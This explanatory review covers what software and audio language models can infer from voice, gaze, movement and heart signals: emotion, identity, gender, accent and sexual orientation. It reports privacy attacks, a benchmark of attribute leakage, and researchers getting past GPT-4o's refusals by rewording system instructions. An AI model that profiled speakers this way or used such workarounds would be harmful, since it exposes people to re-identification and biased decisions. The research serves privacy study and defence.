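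The voice carries something that the words leave out, but hearing it helped the models only under some conditions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 23 of those 39 answers from the audio when the researchers told it to attend to delivery, and four when they gave it a general instruction. Across all turns, two Gemini 2.5 models gained an average of 3 points from hearing the voice, which could be chance, while a newer Gemini model and two small open models did worse with sound than with text.

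Accuracy drops more with new speakers than it did with real calls. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) retrained seven published models twice, first with the same speakers in training and test and then with different ones. Accuracy was 6.9 to 63.1 points lower with different speakers. The table shows some of the results; guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

| Model and collection | Same speakers | New speakers |
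|---|---|---|
| Pretrained speech model, EMO-DB (10 speakers) | 96.8% | 89.9% |
| Pretrained speech model, SAVEE (4 speakers) | 84.4% | 58.8% |
| EmoFormer, EARS (107 speakers) | 80.4% | 49.6% |
| Simple neural network, SAVEE (4 speakers) | 88.1% | 25.0% |

Baah-Mensah and Owusu attribute the loss to models memorising speakers, the flaw that Yeh and colleagues found in depression detectors. Memorising speakers cannot fully explain the loss for EmoFormer and the simple network, because their easier test also contained altered copies of training clips, which the stricter test removed. The pretrained model used no altered copies and kept most of its accuracy on EMO-DB, so a system can learn something about emotional speech that carries over to new speakers.

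Performance across languages depends on what the model predicts. Halmai and Gosztolya (2026), in *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, trained a model on about 100 hours of English podcasts and adapted it to Taiwanese Mandarin. With 10 hours of Mandarin, its arousal estimates correlated at 0.62 with listeners' ratings, slightly above the 0.61 of a model trained on 100 hours of Mandarin alone. For valence, or how pleasant the emotion is, the adapted model needed 20 hours to reach 0.36, and the Mandarin-only model did no better. Arousal seems to sound fairly similar in the two languages, whereas valence is hard to estimate from speech even with a model trained on the same language.

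*EmoNet-Voice* (2025) reports a similar pattern with synthetic voices. Models agreed with expert listeners fairly well on intense emotions such as anger, but poorly on quiet states such as concentration.

Models that combine several signals still perform poorly on unfamiliar data. *SpEmoC* (2026) presents a collection of multi-signal clips and tests a model trained on it, averaging the model's score over seven emotions. The model scored 52.7 on new clips from the same collection but 26.6 and 17.1 on two others. The scores fell partly because the other collections are harder, since models trained on them scored only 38.6 and 12.7 on test clips from those same collections. Speech-only models also perform poorly on unfamiliar data. In *SETEAB* (2026), the best of four averaged 37.5% accuracy when trained on one collection and tested on another.

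### Sweat, heartbeat and pupils

A simultaneous rise in skin conductance, heart rate and pupil size is good evidence of arousal, unless it has a purely physical cause. Skin conductance is how easily a small electric current passes through the skin, and it rises when the sweat glands become active. The nerves that control those glands belong to the system that prepares the body for action, which also speeds up the heart and widens the pupils.

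Pupils also widen with mental effort, for example when someone keeps a long number in mind. A headset maker could use this to learn which part of a game demands the most concentration, but it could not tell from the pupil alone whether the player was enjoying the challenge or dreading a mistake.

Heart rate and skin conductance are not reliable signs of a particular emotion either. Barrett and colleagues cite statistical summaries, covering hundreds of experiments, that found no consistent bodily pattern for any one emotion. When people are angry, their skin conductance may rise, fall or stay the same, and it also rises in other emotions. Some studies report patterns that separate anger from fear or sadness, but later studies find different patterns, even with the same methods and similar participants. Barrett and colleagues leave open the possibility that better instruments will find stable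 patterns.

Companies nevertheless sell such readings under more specific names. Vidal Bustamante, Alama-Maruta and colleagues (2022), in *Should machines be allowed to 'read our minds'?*, describe Fitbit wristbands that combined heart rate, skin conductance, sleep and exercise data into a daily "stress management score". An enjoyable party could also raise heart rate and skin conductance and shorten sleep, so the score might mistake excitement for stress.

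Bodily signals are more useful for detecting physical events. Picard co-founded Empatica, whose wristband detects patterns typical of certain epileptic seizures and alerts carers. The FDA cleared the wristband for people aged six and over. Doctors can establish whether a seizure took place, so the company could find out when its device was wrong.

### Where companies use it

Call centres are an obvious market because they already record their calls. Biometric Update's *The rise of emotion as a trust signal* describes Valence AI, a San Francisco company that analyses live calls and passes the results to staff, sales teams and automated agents. The company reports 92% accuracy on its own benchmark. In a 2024 study of real voice messages, the best model reached 42.6%. Accuracy depends on the number of emotions and the type of speech, so the two figures are not directly comparable, and a buyer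 can infer little from the 92% figure about accuracy on its own callers.

Biometric Update also suggests that banks and insurers might add emotion recognition to fraud checks, for instance to spot when a criminal is pressuring a caller. This could protect some customers, but honest people also get nervous when a bank questions a payment, and a practised fraudster may sound calm.

Vidal Bustamante and colleagues report that companies in several countries have used software to turn a job candidate's tone of voice and facial expressions into an "employability score". An employer who relies on this score makes two weak assumptions, that the software has read the candidate's emotion correctly and that emotion in an interview predicts performance at work. Companies also market emotion recognition for monitoring drivers. Its value there depends on what it is meant to detect, because drooping eyelids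 are direct evidence of sleepiness but a frown is poor evidence of road rage.

In interviews for *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025), call-centre staff said that the software's emotion tags mislabelled normal speech as negative emotion. One said that the tags depended only on volume. Most ignored them because they could hear the customer's mood themselves. The study covered one organisation and did not measure an error rate, but the interviews suggest that the tags added little to what staff could already hear.

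Workers find it harder to ignore a tag when it describes them. Wong and colleagues cite research in which people subject to emotion recognition at work or in hiring saw little benefit and felt that they had to manage the emotions they showed. They also cite an analysis of patent applications for the workplace. Many of the applications treated the software's output as the truth about a person's inner state and suggested using it to hire, to fire or to call the police. Emine Akar, in the Institute for the Future of Work's *When machines misread our feelings* (2025), argues that such monitoring teaches employees to fake cheerfulness. Akar offers no data on how often this happens, but if it does, the software will increasingly measure how well employees act cheerful.

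In 2022 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned organisations that it might investigate them if they didn't assess the risks emotion analysis poses to the public. The regulator considered the technology immature and more prone to error and bias than biometrics that verify identity, according to *Biometrics and Emotion Analysis*, a summary by the law firm Shoosmiths. The 2026 results on real calls and new speakers suggest the concern about accuracy still holds. The EU has gone further and prohibits emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical and safety uses.

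### Differences between groups

Some evidence also supports the regulator's concern about bias. Vidal Bustamante and colleagues cite research in which emotion software rated Black faces as showing more negative emotions than white faces, and other research that found such software more accurate for younger adults than for elderly people. The racial difference appeared whatever expression the person had, according to IEEE EMBS. An employer that used such a tool in interviews could mark down Black candidates for hostility they had not shown.

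These findings concern faces, and voice systems may make different mistakes. Valence AI says it adjusts for pitch and timbre so its model does not confuse a speaker's natural voice with emotion. Language is another likely source of unequal errors. When Zhang and colleagues asked one audio language model to transcribe each clip before judging it, its results improved on all six collections of natural speech in English or Mandarin but not on the one in Urdu, though that collection had only 400 clips.

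An ordinary accuracy test can miss bias that comes from the labels. If listeners tend to hear a certain accent as angry, a model trained on their labels will learn the same bias and still score well when tested against those labels. To find the error, researchers would need to ask the speakers how they felt.

### The agitation score in the bank call

The bank's agitation score most likely estimates how agitated the caller would sound to the people who labelled the training data. Loudness, pitch and speed probably affect it a lot. The score may be useful for finding calls that sound heated, since a supervisor cannot listen to every call.

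Even then, many flags would be wrong. The best systems that Michael and colleagues tested had a balanced accuracy of about 72%. In the 24 calls where they labelled every usable turn, 11.5% of turns were labelled as frustrated. If a detector caught 72% of the frustrated turns and correctly cleared 72% of the others, just one flag in four would be right, meaning only that a listener would agree with it. That share might be lower in ordinary bank calls, because the researchers chose calls likely to contain frustration.

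The bank could easily read more into the score. It might treat a loud caller as hostile when the person is hard of hearing or standing beside a road. It might mistake fear about money for dishonesty and send the caller to the fraud team, or treat anger about a wrong fee as a sign that the customer won't pay. If it also scores its staff, an employee who takes the most difficult calls could look like the one who upsets customers.

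A low score can mislead as well. A customer who answers "fine" and "yes" in a flat voice gives the software little evidence of emotion, but may be the most distressed caller. If the bank offers extra help only to callers who sound agitated, that customer won't get it. An employee could find out more by asking whether the repayments are manageable.

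## Can signals collected for another purpose reveal who someone is?

A recording of someone's voice, gaze or movement can reveal who they are if there is another recording of the same person to compare it with. Recognition starts with enrolment, in which software turns a sample from a known person into a template, usually an embedding such as a voiceprint. The software converts each new sample in the same way, calculates how similar the result is to the template, and reports a match if the similarity is above a threshold.

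### One person or thousands

A bank verifying a caller who gives an account number only has to compare the caller's voice with the voiceprint stored for that account. Identifying an unknown speaker is harder because the voice has to be compared with a whole collection of voiceprints, and each one from a different person adds another chance of a false match.

If a fraction f of comparisons between different people wrongly produce a match, a search through N strangers gives f × N false matches on average. *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues, 2026) tested a voice network with an equal error rate of 0.9%. If a bank used the threshold that gives this rate, a thief claiming to be one particular customer would get through about once in 110 attempts, but a search through the voiceprints of 100,000 customers would turn up about 900 wrong people. The bank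 could raise the threshold to reduce false matches, but it would then miss the right person more often.

An accuracy figure for identification therefore means little without the number of candidates. *SoK* (Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 papers on movement data from headsets, notes that 50% accuracy is no better than guessing between two people but far better than guessing among 55,000, where chance is about 0.0018%.

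### Movement in virtual reality

A virtual-reality headset needs the position and angle of the head and both hand controllers to draw the scene, so it records them, usually at least 60 times a second. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether those measurements identify the player. It used recordings from Beat Saber, a game in which players slice approaching blocks in time to music. The recordings came from 55,541 people in more than 40 countries, who had uploaded them to a public leaderboard to prove their scores.

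For each sliced block, the team summarised the second before the cut and the second after it in 232 numbers, such as the greatest height of the headset and the speed of the cut. They trained their models on five minutes of these samples per player. A single model for all players would have needed too much memory, so they split the players among ten models, split them differently among another ten, and combined the predictions. Five more models separated players whom the others tended to confuse.

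The system picked the right player 48% of the time from two seconds of movement, 73% from ten seconds and 94% from 100 seconds. The test recordings almost always came from different days than the training recordings, so the system had not simply learned where a player stood in the room on a particular day.

Body size explains much of this success. Each bit of information halves the group a person could belong to, so singling out one of 55,541 players takes about 15.8 bits. According to Nair and colleagues, the eight most useful measurements, which mostly reflect height and arm length, provide about 12 bits, enough to tell around 4,000 people apart. The rest had to come from how people move.

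The task was easier than a real search because every player in the test was also in the training data, so the system never had to recognise that someone was a stranger. The system also matched players only to accounts, so an attacker would still need to connect an account to a name.

Beat Saber players repeat similar movements thousands of times, which may make them unusually easy to recognise. In *Movement- and Traffic-based User Identification in Commercial Virtual Reality Applications*, Baldoni, Benhamadi and colleagues (2025) used recordings of 60 people who each played two of four games, so each game had 30 players. When the models were trained and tested on the same session of the same game, the best were at least 95% accurate on Beat Saber and a forklift simulator, and about 80% accurate on a shooting game and a cooking game. When the team trained the models on one of a person's games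 and tested them on the other, accuracy fell below 30%. Guessing would be right 3% of the time, so some information may have carried over between games, but far too little to identify people reliably.

The method may partly explain that drop, because the games in each pair were deliberately different and the models were trained to match samples to a fixed list of players. *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (Frizzo, Genilotti and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Schach, Rack and colleagues that reached 78.5% across five games with a model trained to judge how similar two samples are. The two figures are hard to compare because the games and players differed, but it would be unwise to rely on switching games to protect privacy.

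Baldoni and colleagues also identified players without movement data, using only the amount of data travelling between the headset and the computer. They picked the right player out of 30 more than 80% of the time in every game. Someone who can observe a network connection might therefore recognise a player without access to the headset or the game.

The way people move also changes over time. In *Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion*, Miller, Nair and colleagues (2024) followed 183 students through weekly virtual reality classes, where they mostly talked in groups and built things. The table shows how much the identification accuracy depended on the test.

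| Test data | Correctly identified among 183 |
|---|---|
| About 5 minutes, from weeks not used in training | 49% |
| Two sessions of about 25 minutes, from weeks not used in training | 78% |
| About 5 minutes, from a session also used in training | 72% |
| About 5 minutes from each of eight sessions also used in training | 100% |

The researchers trained the model on one week's data and tested it on another's to isolate the effect of delay. They estimated that it would rank the true person above a randomly chosen classmate 86% of the time after one week and 74% after seven, where guessing gives 50%. The model used only speed and acceleration, so it could not measure height directly. A system that included height would probably lose less accuracy, because an adult's height does not change in seven weeks.

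### Eye movements

*Establishing a Baseline for Gaze-driven Authentication Performance in VR* (Lohr, Proulx and Komogortsev, 2024) is the largest test of recognizing people from their gaze. It used data from 9,202 people, recorded with a headset whose eye tracking is about as good as a Meta Quest Pro's. It trained models on 6,747 of them and tested the models on the rest, who followed a jumping dot for 20 seconds. When set to accept only one impostor in 50,000, the best system rejected the right person 2.4% of the time. This meets an industry standard for unlocking devices, although each person's two recordings were only a short time apart.

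Most of the improvement came from giving the system more information about the eyes.

| Information used | Right person rejected |
|---|---|
| Line of sight of one eye | 99.2% |
| Line of sight of both eyes | 93.1% |
| Line of sight and direction of the eyeball, both eyes | 17.7% |
| The same, with four models and longer training | 2.4% |

A person's line of sight is at a slight angle to the direction in which the eyeball points, because the most sensitive part of the retina is not exactly opposite the pupil. A headset estimates this angle during calibration, when a new user looks at a few targets. Lohr and colleagues suggest that the angle may be highly distinctive. If so, a company that deletes its gaze recordings but keeps the calibration settings may still hold data that identifies the user.

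The researchers also found that verification stayed equally accurate as the number of people grew, while identification got worse. They estimated that identification would be no better than chance among about 148,000 people. This estimate is weak reassurance because they extrapolated about thirtyfold from groups of up to about 5,000, using a model that rejected the right person about 70% of the time at the strict threshold. Their best system might still do better than chance in a much larger group.

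### Heart signals

The shape of an electrocardiogram (ECG) depends partly on the heart's anatomy. Researchers have used ECGs to recognise people since 2001, with accuracies between 75% and 100% depending on the device and the time between recordings, according to *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025). Hospitals and universities nevertheless publish ECGs without names because they consider it unlikely that anyone will link them to a person.

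*Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing* (Wang, Khatibi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a hypothetical attacker with ECGs from some known people could find those people among unnamed recordings that also include strangers. The test used five public ECG collections with just over 100 people in total. The software picks the most likely person, then rejects the match if its confidence is too low. It reached 85% accuracy, wrongly matched 15.6% of strangers to known people, and failed to recognise 12.8% of the known people.

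Its errors with strangers would be a serious problem in a larger search. If the attacker searched 10,000 unnamed ECGs, 100 of them from people the attacker knew, the same error rates would produce at most 87 correct matches and about 1,540 false ones.

Even the 85% may be too high for realistic conditions. The researchers took the attacker's data from the same collections as the targets, whereas a real attacker might have to match a hospital ECG with one from a watch. The five collections also differ in equipment and in patients' illnesses, so a model could narrow the search considerably by recognising which collection an ECG came from. The smallest collection has only seven people. The study shows that unnamed ECGs can carry identifying information, but it does not show that a stranger could reliably find someone in a hospital's archive. It also does not cover the optical pulse sensor in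 an ordinary fitness watch.

### A profile instead of a template

Someone without a template can still narrow down who is speaking by combining inferred attributes. Suppose 20,000 customers phone a bank about late payments in a month, and a recording of one call leaks without the caller's name. The table compares two callers who differ only in accent. The shares are invented, and the calculation assumes the attributes are independent.

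| Attribute inferred from the recording | Caller with a rare accent | Caller with a common accent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Woman (50% of callers) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Over 60 (20%) | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Accent (1% or 80%) | 20 | 1,600 |
| Works in health care (5%) | 1 | 80 |

No single attribute identifies either woman, but four together identify the one with the rare accent. The other is still one of 80 people who share the same four. This kind of protection is therefore weakest for members of small minorities.

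The classifiers that infer these attributes make many mistakes, but the mistakes gave speakers only limited protection in a test by Rahman and colleagues. The test used 72 celebrities and the four classifiers for gender, age, accent and profession. Of the speakers, 38.9% had a unique combination of true attributes, and 31.9% had a unique combination when the attributes were inferred from many utterances. The errors also left some people more exposed, because the share of speakers in a group of fewer than ten with the same combination rose from 72% to 81%.

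The team then simulated an attacker who had one unnamed utterance from each of the 72 speakers and many named utterances from the same people. The attacker inferred a profile from each set and looked for an exact match, choosing at random if several people fit. The attacker identified the right speaker about 33% of the time, compared with 1.4% for a random guess.

If the classifiers' errors were independent, they would get all four attributes right for only about a quarter of single utterances. The attack can still work when an attribute is wrong, because classifiers tend to repeat their mistakes. If the software labels an Irish speaker as Scottish in both recordings, the profiles still match. When the attacker compared the inferred profiles with people's true attributes instead, the success rate fell to 28%.

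These percentages would be much lower in a large population. The classifiers distinguish 1,044 combinations, which is plenty for 72 celebrities with many different nationalities. Among a million bank customers, each combination would cover about 960 people on average, so an attacker would need further details. A call about a late payment often includes details such as the amount owed or the due date.

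### Sex, ethnicity and sexual orientation

Software can also place people in a group without identifying them. Khan and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict gender from the embeddings of 11 recognition models. Accuracy was 86–95% for voice, 57–78% for gaze and 50–70% for walking.

The lowest gaze figure is not evidence that gaze data reveals gender, because 57% of the participants in that collection were men and always answering "man" would be right just as often. The voice figures may understate the risk. Rahman and colleagues reached 99% with embeddings from the same type of network, perhaps because they trained their classifier on many more speakers. Such a classifier also works on people who never enrolled, so a bank could apply one to any caller.

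There is less evidence about ethnicity. Ibragimov and colleagues list race among the characteristics that movement data might reveal, but only eight of the 62 attack studies they reviewed were about demographic characteristics of any kind, while 49 were about recognition. In speech, accent can serve as a rough proxy for ethnicity, but it mostly reflects where and among whom someone learned to speak. Rahman and colleagues trained their accent classifier on nationality labels. A bank that treated accent as ethnicity would misclassify many people who grew up in a different country from their parents.

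Between the 1950s and the 1970s, the Canadian government funded experiments to identify homosexual people, whom it considered a security risk, by how their pupils reacted to pictures. The experiments failed. The pictures varied in brightness, which changes pupil size by itself, and the researchers measured tiny changes by hand.

Rieger and Savin-Williams (2012), in *The Eyes Have It*, tested the idea again with better equipment and 325 volunteers who had stated their orientation. Participants sat in a dimly lit room with their heads on a mount and watched 30-second videos of a naked man or woman masturbating, and landscape films for comparison. The researchers adjusted the videos to similar brightness, recorded the pupil every two milliseconds and compared each person's reactions with that person's own average.

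In general, pupils widened in line with the orientation people had reported, but the same reaction was linked to different orientations in men and women. Among men, strong widening to both sexes was most common in those who were bisexual, while among women it was most common in those who were heterosexual. Later studies have not settled the pattern for women. *Measurement of Sexual Interests with Pupillary Responses* (Attard-Johnson, Vasilev and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments in which heterosexual women's pupils were larger for men, larger for women or the same for both.

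The laboratory study shows that pupil responses carry some information about sexual interest, but not how often a commercial headset would be right about an individual. Two groups can differ clearly on average even when many of their members respond alike. The participants were also willing to tell researchers their orientation, whereas the people most at risk from such a system keep theirs private. Since most people are heterosexual, even a fairly accurate system would wrongly label many of them.

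A virtual-reality headset would have some of the laboratory's advantages, because it blocks most outside light, keeps the camera close to the eye and controls what the wearer sees. It might not need explicit videos either, since Attard-Johnson and Bindemann (2017), in *Sex-specific but not sexually explicit*, found similar reactions to naked and dressed people. A company could in principle show a user a series of clothing advertisements matched for brightness. In ordinary use, though, brightness and mental effort vary constantly, and both affect the pupil. With a laptop camera, tilting the head towards a lamp would also make the pupil shrink.

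### What removing the names achieves

Removing names hides whose recording it is from a casual reader, such as an employee who opens the wrong file, but not from anyone who has another sample from the same person. Ibragimov and colleagues make this point about virtual reality, where people may feel hidden behind a new username and avatar but still move in the same way. Other users can record the avatar, and researchers have already assembled public recordings of as many as 105,000 players.

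The risk depends on what the holder of a recording can compare it with. If the bank removes names and account numbers from its calls, it can restore many of them using the voiceprints it keeps for logins. A software company that receives the unnamed calls might not know who anyone is, but it could recognise that two calls came from the same person and combine what each reveals. European guidance on anonymisation, which Rahman and colleagues cite, counts both linking records in this way and singling out one person as risks.

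An outsider would need a voice sample with a name attached, perhaps from a podcast or a video posted online. Searching 100,000 unnamed callers for that voice would produce hundreds of false matches at the threshold used earlier. But the outsider could first use accent, age and the subject of the call to narrow the search to 20 people. The same software would produce only about 0.2 false matches on average among them, so a match would be much more convincing. Removing more details from the file makes it harder to narrow the search, but some of them can still be inferred from the voice. Altering the voice or adding noise to gaze data could offer more protection, but would make the recording less useful.

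## What do general-purpose AI models infer about people without being built to?

Each classifier described so far needed someone to train it for one task on labelled recordings. An audio language model is a general-purpose model that accepts sound. A bank employee could upload a call to one and type "How old is the caller?" or "What does this person earn?", and many of these models will produce an answer.

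### How sound reaches the language model

In early voice assistants, one program transcribed the speech and passed only the text to a language model, which therefore received no information about pitch, accent or tone. *The Model Hears You* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) calls this design a cascade. Many newer systems skip the transcript and give the language model numbers computed from the sound.

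Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*, describe three parts: an encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder cuts the recording into short, overlapping windows. If the recording has T samples, each window covers W samples and each starts H samples after the last, the number of windows is

L = ⌊(T − W) / H⌋ + 1

With typical settings (16,000 samples a second, a window length of W = 400 samples and a step of H = 160 samples), one second of speech gives 98 windows. The encoder turns them into a sequence of embeddings, and the projector converts each embedding to the size the language model needs. In Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba, the size goes from 1,280 numbers to 4,096. The language model then reads the embeddings together with the typed question and writes its answer one word at a time.

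Many encoders come from Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model. Its training rewards getting the words right but doesn't reward discarding information about the speaker. That information probably helps with transcription, because the same vowel sounds different when spoken by a child or an adult, or by a Scot or an Indian.

Researchers test what an encoder retains with probes, simple classifiers like those that Chiu and colleagues trained on the internal layers of speech models. In *Beyond Transcription* (2025), Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues recovered gender from Whisper's encoder with 94.6% accuracy and identified which of four accents a speaker had with 97.0%. In *Where Does Timbre Hide?* (2026), probes told individual speakers apart with 97.5% accuracy at an early layer of a Whisper model and 92.0% at the last. Age is much harder to recover. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*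 (2026) reports a score of 0.40 for five age bands, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.20.

Audio models don't need speech training to identify speakers. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) tested four embeddings made for recognising sounds in general, and all four did better than chance at identifying which of five people was speaking.

### The HearSay benchmark

In *HearSay Benchmark*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested what someone without the technical skill to use a probe could learn about a speaker by simply asking an audio language model. They asked 13 models about eight attributes, using 22,064 clips. Most clips came from public lectures, with labels taken from the speakers' official biographies and public records. An AI agent extracted these labels, the team discarded any that the agent had only deduced, and people checked the rest. The weight and health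 data and some of the ages came from existing research collections.

The study measures accuracy as the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, counting refusals as wrong. The refusal rate is the share it declines to answer. The "blind bias rate" is how often a model chooses each category when the audio is empty. A model that chooses "middle income" as often for silence as for speech is not using the voice.

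The paper's appendix gives examples of every possible answer, so readers can calculate how well guessing would do if the answers were equally common.

| Attribute | Possible answers | Random guess | Average of nine open models | Best of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 50% | 92.9% | 96.4% |
| Health | 2 | 50% | 42.9% | 49.6% |
| Income | 3 | 33% | 25.9% | 61.2% |
| Social stratum | 3 | 33% | 26.6% | 47.2% |
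| Age | 4 | 25% | 30.5% | 50.3% |
| Education | 4 | 25% | 14.5% | 58.3% |
| Weight | 4 | 25% | 25.0% | 43.8% |
| Accent | 7 | 14% | 25.9% | 54.1% |

The open models were reliable only on gender. On average, they also did better than chance on accent and slightly better than chance on age, but they did no better than chance on weight and worse on the other four. They could score below chance because the prompt did not list the permitted answers, so a model could give an answer that matched none of them.

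None of the 13 models beat chance on health, even when refusals were excluded. This may be partly because the recordings are 1,452 coughs, sighs, laughs and similar sounds that contributors to *Vocalsound* (2022) made on request. In one of HearSay's examples, a model decides that a speaker is probably ill because a low sigh suggests exhaustion, but the speaker had sighed because a researcher asked them to. The result therefore has little bearing on specialised disease detectors, which mostly analyse speech.

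The high scores on income and education need more caution. Both come from one model, Qwen3-Omni-Flash, which scored only 8% on social stratum, a closely related attribute. The silent test also suggests that the 33% baseline for income may be too low. MERaLiON had the second-best income score, 51.7%, yet Wang and colleagues list it among the models whose answers stayed close to those they gave for silence. If a nearly fixed guess can be right half the time, the income groups were probably uneven, and Qwen3-Omni-Flash's 61.2% is less impressive than the 33% baseline makes it look.

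To check that the models used the voice and not the words, the team also tested them on transcripts alone. Even the best transcript scores were below chance. The models probably often declined to answer or gave answers that fitted no category, since random guessing would have matched chance. The low scores therefore don't show that the words were uninformative. Words may also have helped in the audio test, where one model gave the speaker's vocabulary as part of its reason for answering "middle class".

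Wang and colleagues also asked models to reason step by step before answering, and concluded that this makes capable models more intrusive. They report that it raised Qwen3-Omni-Flash's accuracy on accent by 22.1% and lowered Kimi-Audio's score on income by 13.7%. But Kimi-Audio scored only 2.0% on income in the main results, so the changes cannot all be percentage points from those results, and their size is unclear.

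### The labels and the judge

Lecturers differ from bank customers in that they are used to speaking in public. A good microphone and polished delivery may correlate with education and income in lectures but not in phone calls. Some lecturers may also be well known enough for a model to recognise them. In one example, a model inferred a low income from a rough, breathy voice and unpolished delivery, and it might infer the same about a bank customer with a cold.

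Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each answer was right, and its standard seems to have been loose. The appendix lists two nearly identical answers as successes. Both estimate an age of 50 to 60, but one speaker is labelled "senior adult" and the other "the elderly". The appendix also counts "Master's or Doctorate" as a correct answer for a master's degree.

HearSay's judge may have been too strict with evasive replies, and many of the answers it marked wrong were probably evasions. GPT-4o-Audio refused 63.4% of the gender questions and got 4.3% right, so only about 12% of the answers it did give were marked correct, compared with 50% for random guessing. In *Hearing Health in Home Healthcare* (2025), GPT-4o-audio identified gender correctly 86% of the time. The two tests may also have used different versions of the model, since HearSay's appendix lists the smaller GPT-4o-mini-audio.

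Wang and colleagues call the leakage an emergent property of pre-training, meaning that nobody trained the models to do it. This may not be true of gender, because the training data may have included questions about speakers, with answers. Developers rarely disclose that data, as *SEA-SpeechBench* (2026) points out.

### When models refuse

GPT-4o-Audio refused far more questions than the other models. Most open models answered nearly everything, with a few exceptions such as MiniCPM-o-2.6, which refused 96% of questions about income. Six models were then tested with a defensive prompt that asked them to respect privacy and avoid speculating about sensitive attributes. The table shows the share of questions refused.

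| Attribute | GPT-4o-Audio | Six other models | The same six with the defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 100% | 17.1% | 54.4% |
| Income | 94.2% | 27.8% | 99.9% |
| Education | 65.0% | 5.2% | 58.0% |
| Gender | 63.4% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Accent | 54.4% | 0.1% | 14.5% |
| Social stratum | 49.3% | 7.2% | 55.2% |
| Age | 25.9% | 1.2% | 31.6% |
| Health | 20.2% | 15.0% | 43.7% |

(The paper gives 37.7% for weight in the last column, but its own figures for the six models average 54.4%.)

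The defensive prompt stopped nearly all guesses about income (99.93%) but made no difference to guesses about gender. Its wording may explain this, because a model that can easily infer gender may not treat the answer as speculation. The defensive prompt also changed the model's role from "Forensic Vocal Profiler" to helpful assistant, so some of the extra refusals may have come from no longer ordering the model to profile people.

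Whether a model refuses also depends on the task. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) found that GPT-4o refused most tasks about speakers. On SEA-SpeechBench, it refused 89.5% of speaker-recognition questions and was right every time it answered, which suggests it could have answered more of them. In the healthcare study, however, it reported gender without much difficulty.

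Researchers do not agree on what a good refusal is either. The benchmark *AudioTrust* (2025) counts any estimate of age, even a wrong one, as a privacy failure. It gives only partial credit for a response that age cannot be inferred from the audio. To score higher, the response must show that the model is declining to protect privacy. The benchmark therefore rewards considerate wording without measuring what the model has encoded.

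### What a refusal leaves in the model

In the design described above, the encoder processes the sound separately from the question, so an instruction not to reveal gender cannot change the encoder's output. Training the language model to refuse doesn't change that output either if the encoder is frozen, as Glazer and colleagues say it is in Qwen2-Audio.

Experiments show that a model can hold information about a speaker internally even when its answers are wrong. When Glazer and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio for a speaker's gender, it was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 94.6% for the probe on its encoder. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap for speaking style. They used recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, including whispering and laughing, and tested each probe on a speaker left out of its training. Probes on the encoders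 of four models identified the style 82–85% of the time. When asked to describe the tone, three of the models were right only 20–54% of the time.

Qwen2-Audio correctly described only 1% of the whispered clips, but a probe of the model's internal activations could identify the speaking style about 78–80% of the time at every layer of its language model. The information reached the part of the model that writes the answer but rarely appeared in the answer.

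*AudioLens* (Yang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) examined which answer each layer of a model favoured. When the model's final answer was wrong, the correct answer was often strongest in the middle layers and then faded. Feeding information from earlier layers into later ones improved accuracy by a relative 16.3% without further training.

None of these experiments tested refusals directly, but a refusal is even weaker evidence that the information is gone from the model. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can train a probe to look for it without asking the question that triggers the refusal. A customer who uses a closed model only through a chat window or programming interface usually cannot, though the company that runs it can.

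The voice can also influence a model's answers to other questions. He and colleagues gave GPT-4o recordings of 43 synthetic voices, all saying "I consider myself a great construction worker", and asked whether to promote the speaker. The model recommended promotion for 13 of the 20 male voices and 8 of the 23 female ones. With so few voices, some of the gap could be due to chance, and other versions of the test showed less bias or none. But all 43 voices said the same words, so the differences had to come from the sound. If the bank asked a model whether to extend a loan, a rule against stating the caller's gender would not stop the voice from affecting the recommendation.

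### What developers promise

According to He and colleagues, OpenAI's published 2024 safety policies for GPT-4o prohibited inferring a speaker's identity, gender or emotional state from their voice, and OpenAI trained the model to refuse such requests. The researchers got past most of the refusals by rewording the standing instructions sent with each request.

They then played GPT-4o recent clips of 12 public figures, leaving out any clip whose transcript alone identified the speaker. The model refused to answer for between 1.5% and 16.1% of the clips, depending on the person. When it answered, it correctly named Donald Trump every time, Kamala Harris 72% of the time and the poet Ocean Vuong 11.5% of the time. This is a serious failure of the safeguard, but it does not mean that GPT-4o could name an ordinary bank customer, whose voice it is unlikely to have encountered with a name attached.

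The team also instructed GPT-4o to refuse to identify emotions in a workplace, then asked it to do so for a law firm. It refused for only 43.1% of the 174 clips. When given transcripts instead of audio, it refused every time.

Outsiders find it hard to check such promises. According to He and colleagues, many open-model projects do not test for these risks, and companies with closed models often test but keep the tests private. He and colleagues therefore recommend giving a language model the sound only when the task requires it. For example, a bank that wants a call summarized could send a transcript instead of the recording.

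### Newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in HearSay, but the newer ones are not consistently better at describing speakers. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) tested four live voice models that June, using scripts whose wording could suggest a different answer from the speaker's voice. OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 named the right accent in at most one of 15 attempts per speaker. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni Plus was right 13 times out of 15 for an Indian speaker and 10 times each for an Australian and a French speaker, but never for a Mandarin speaker.

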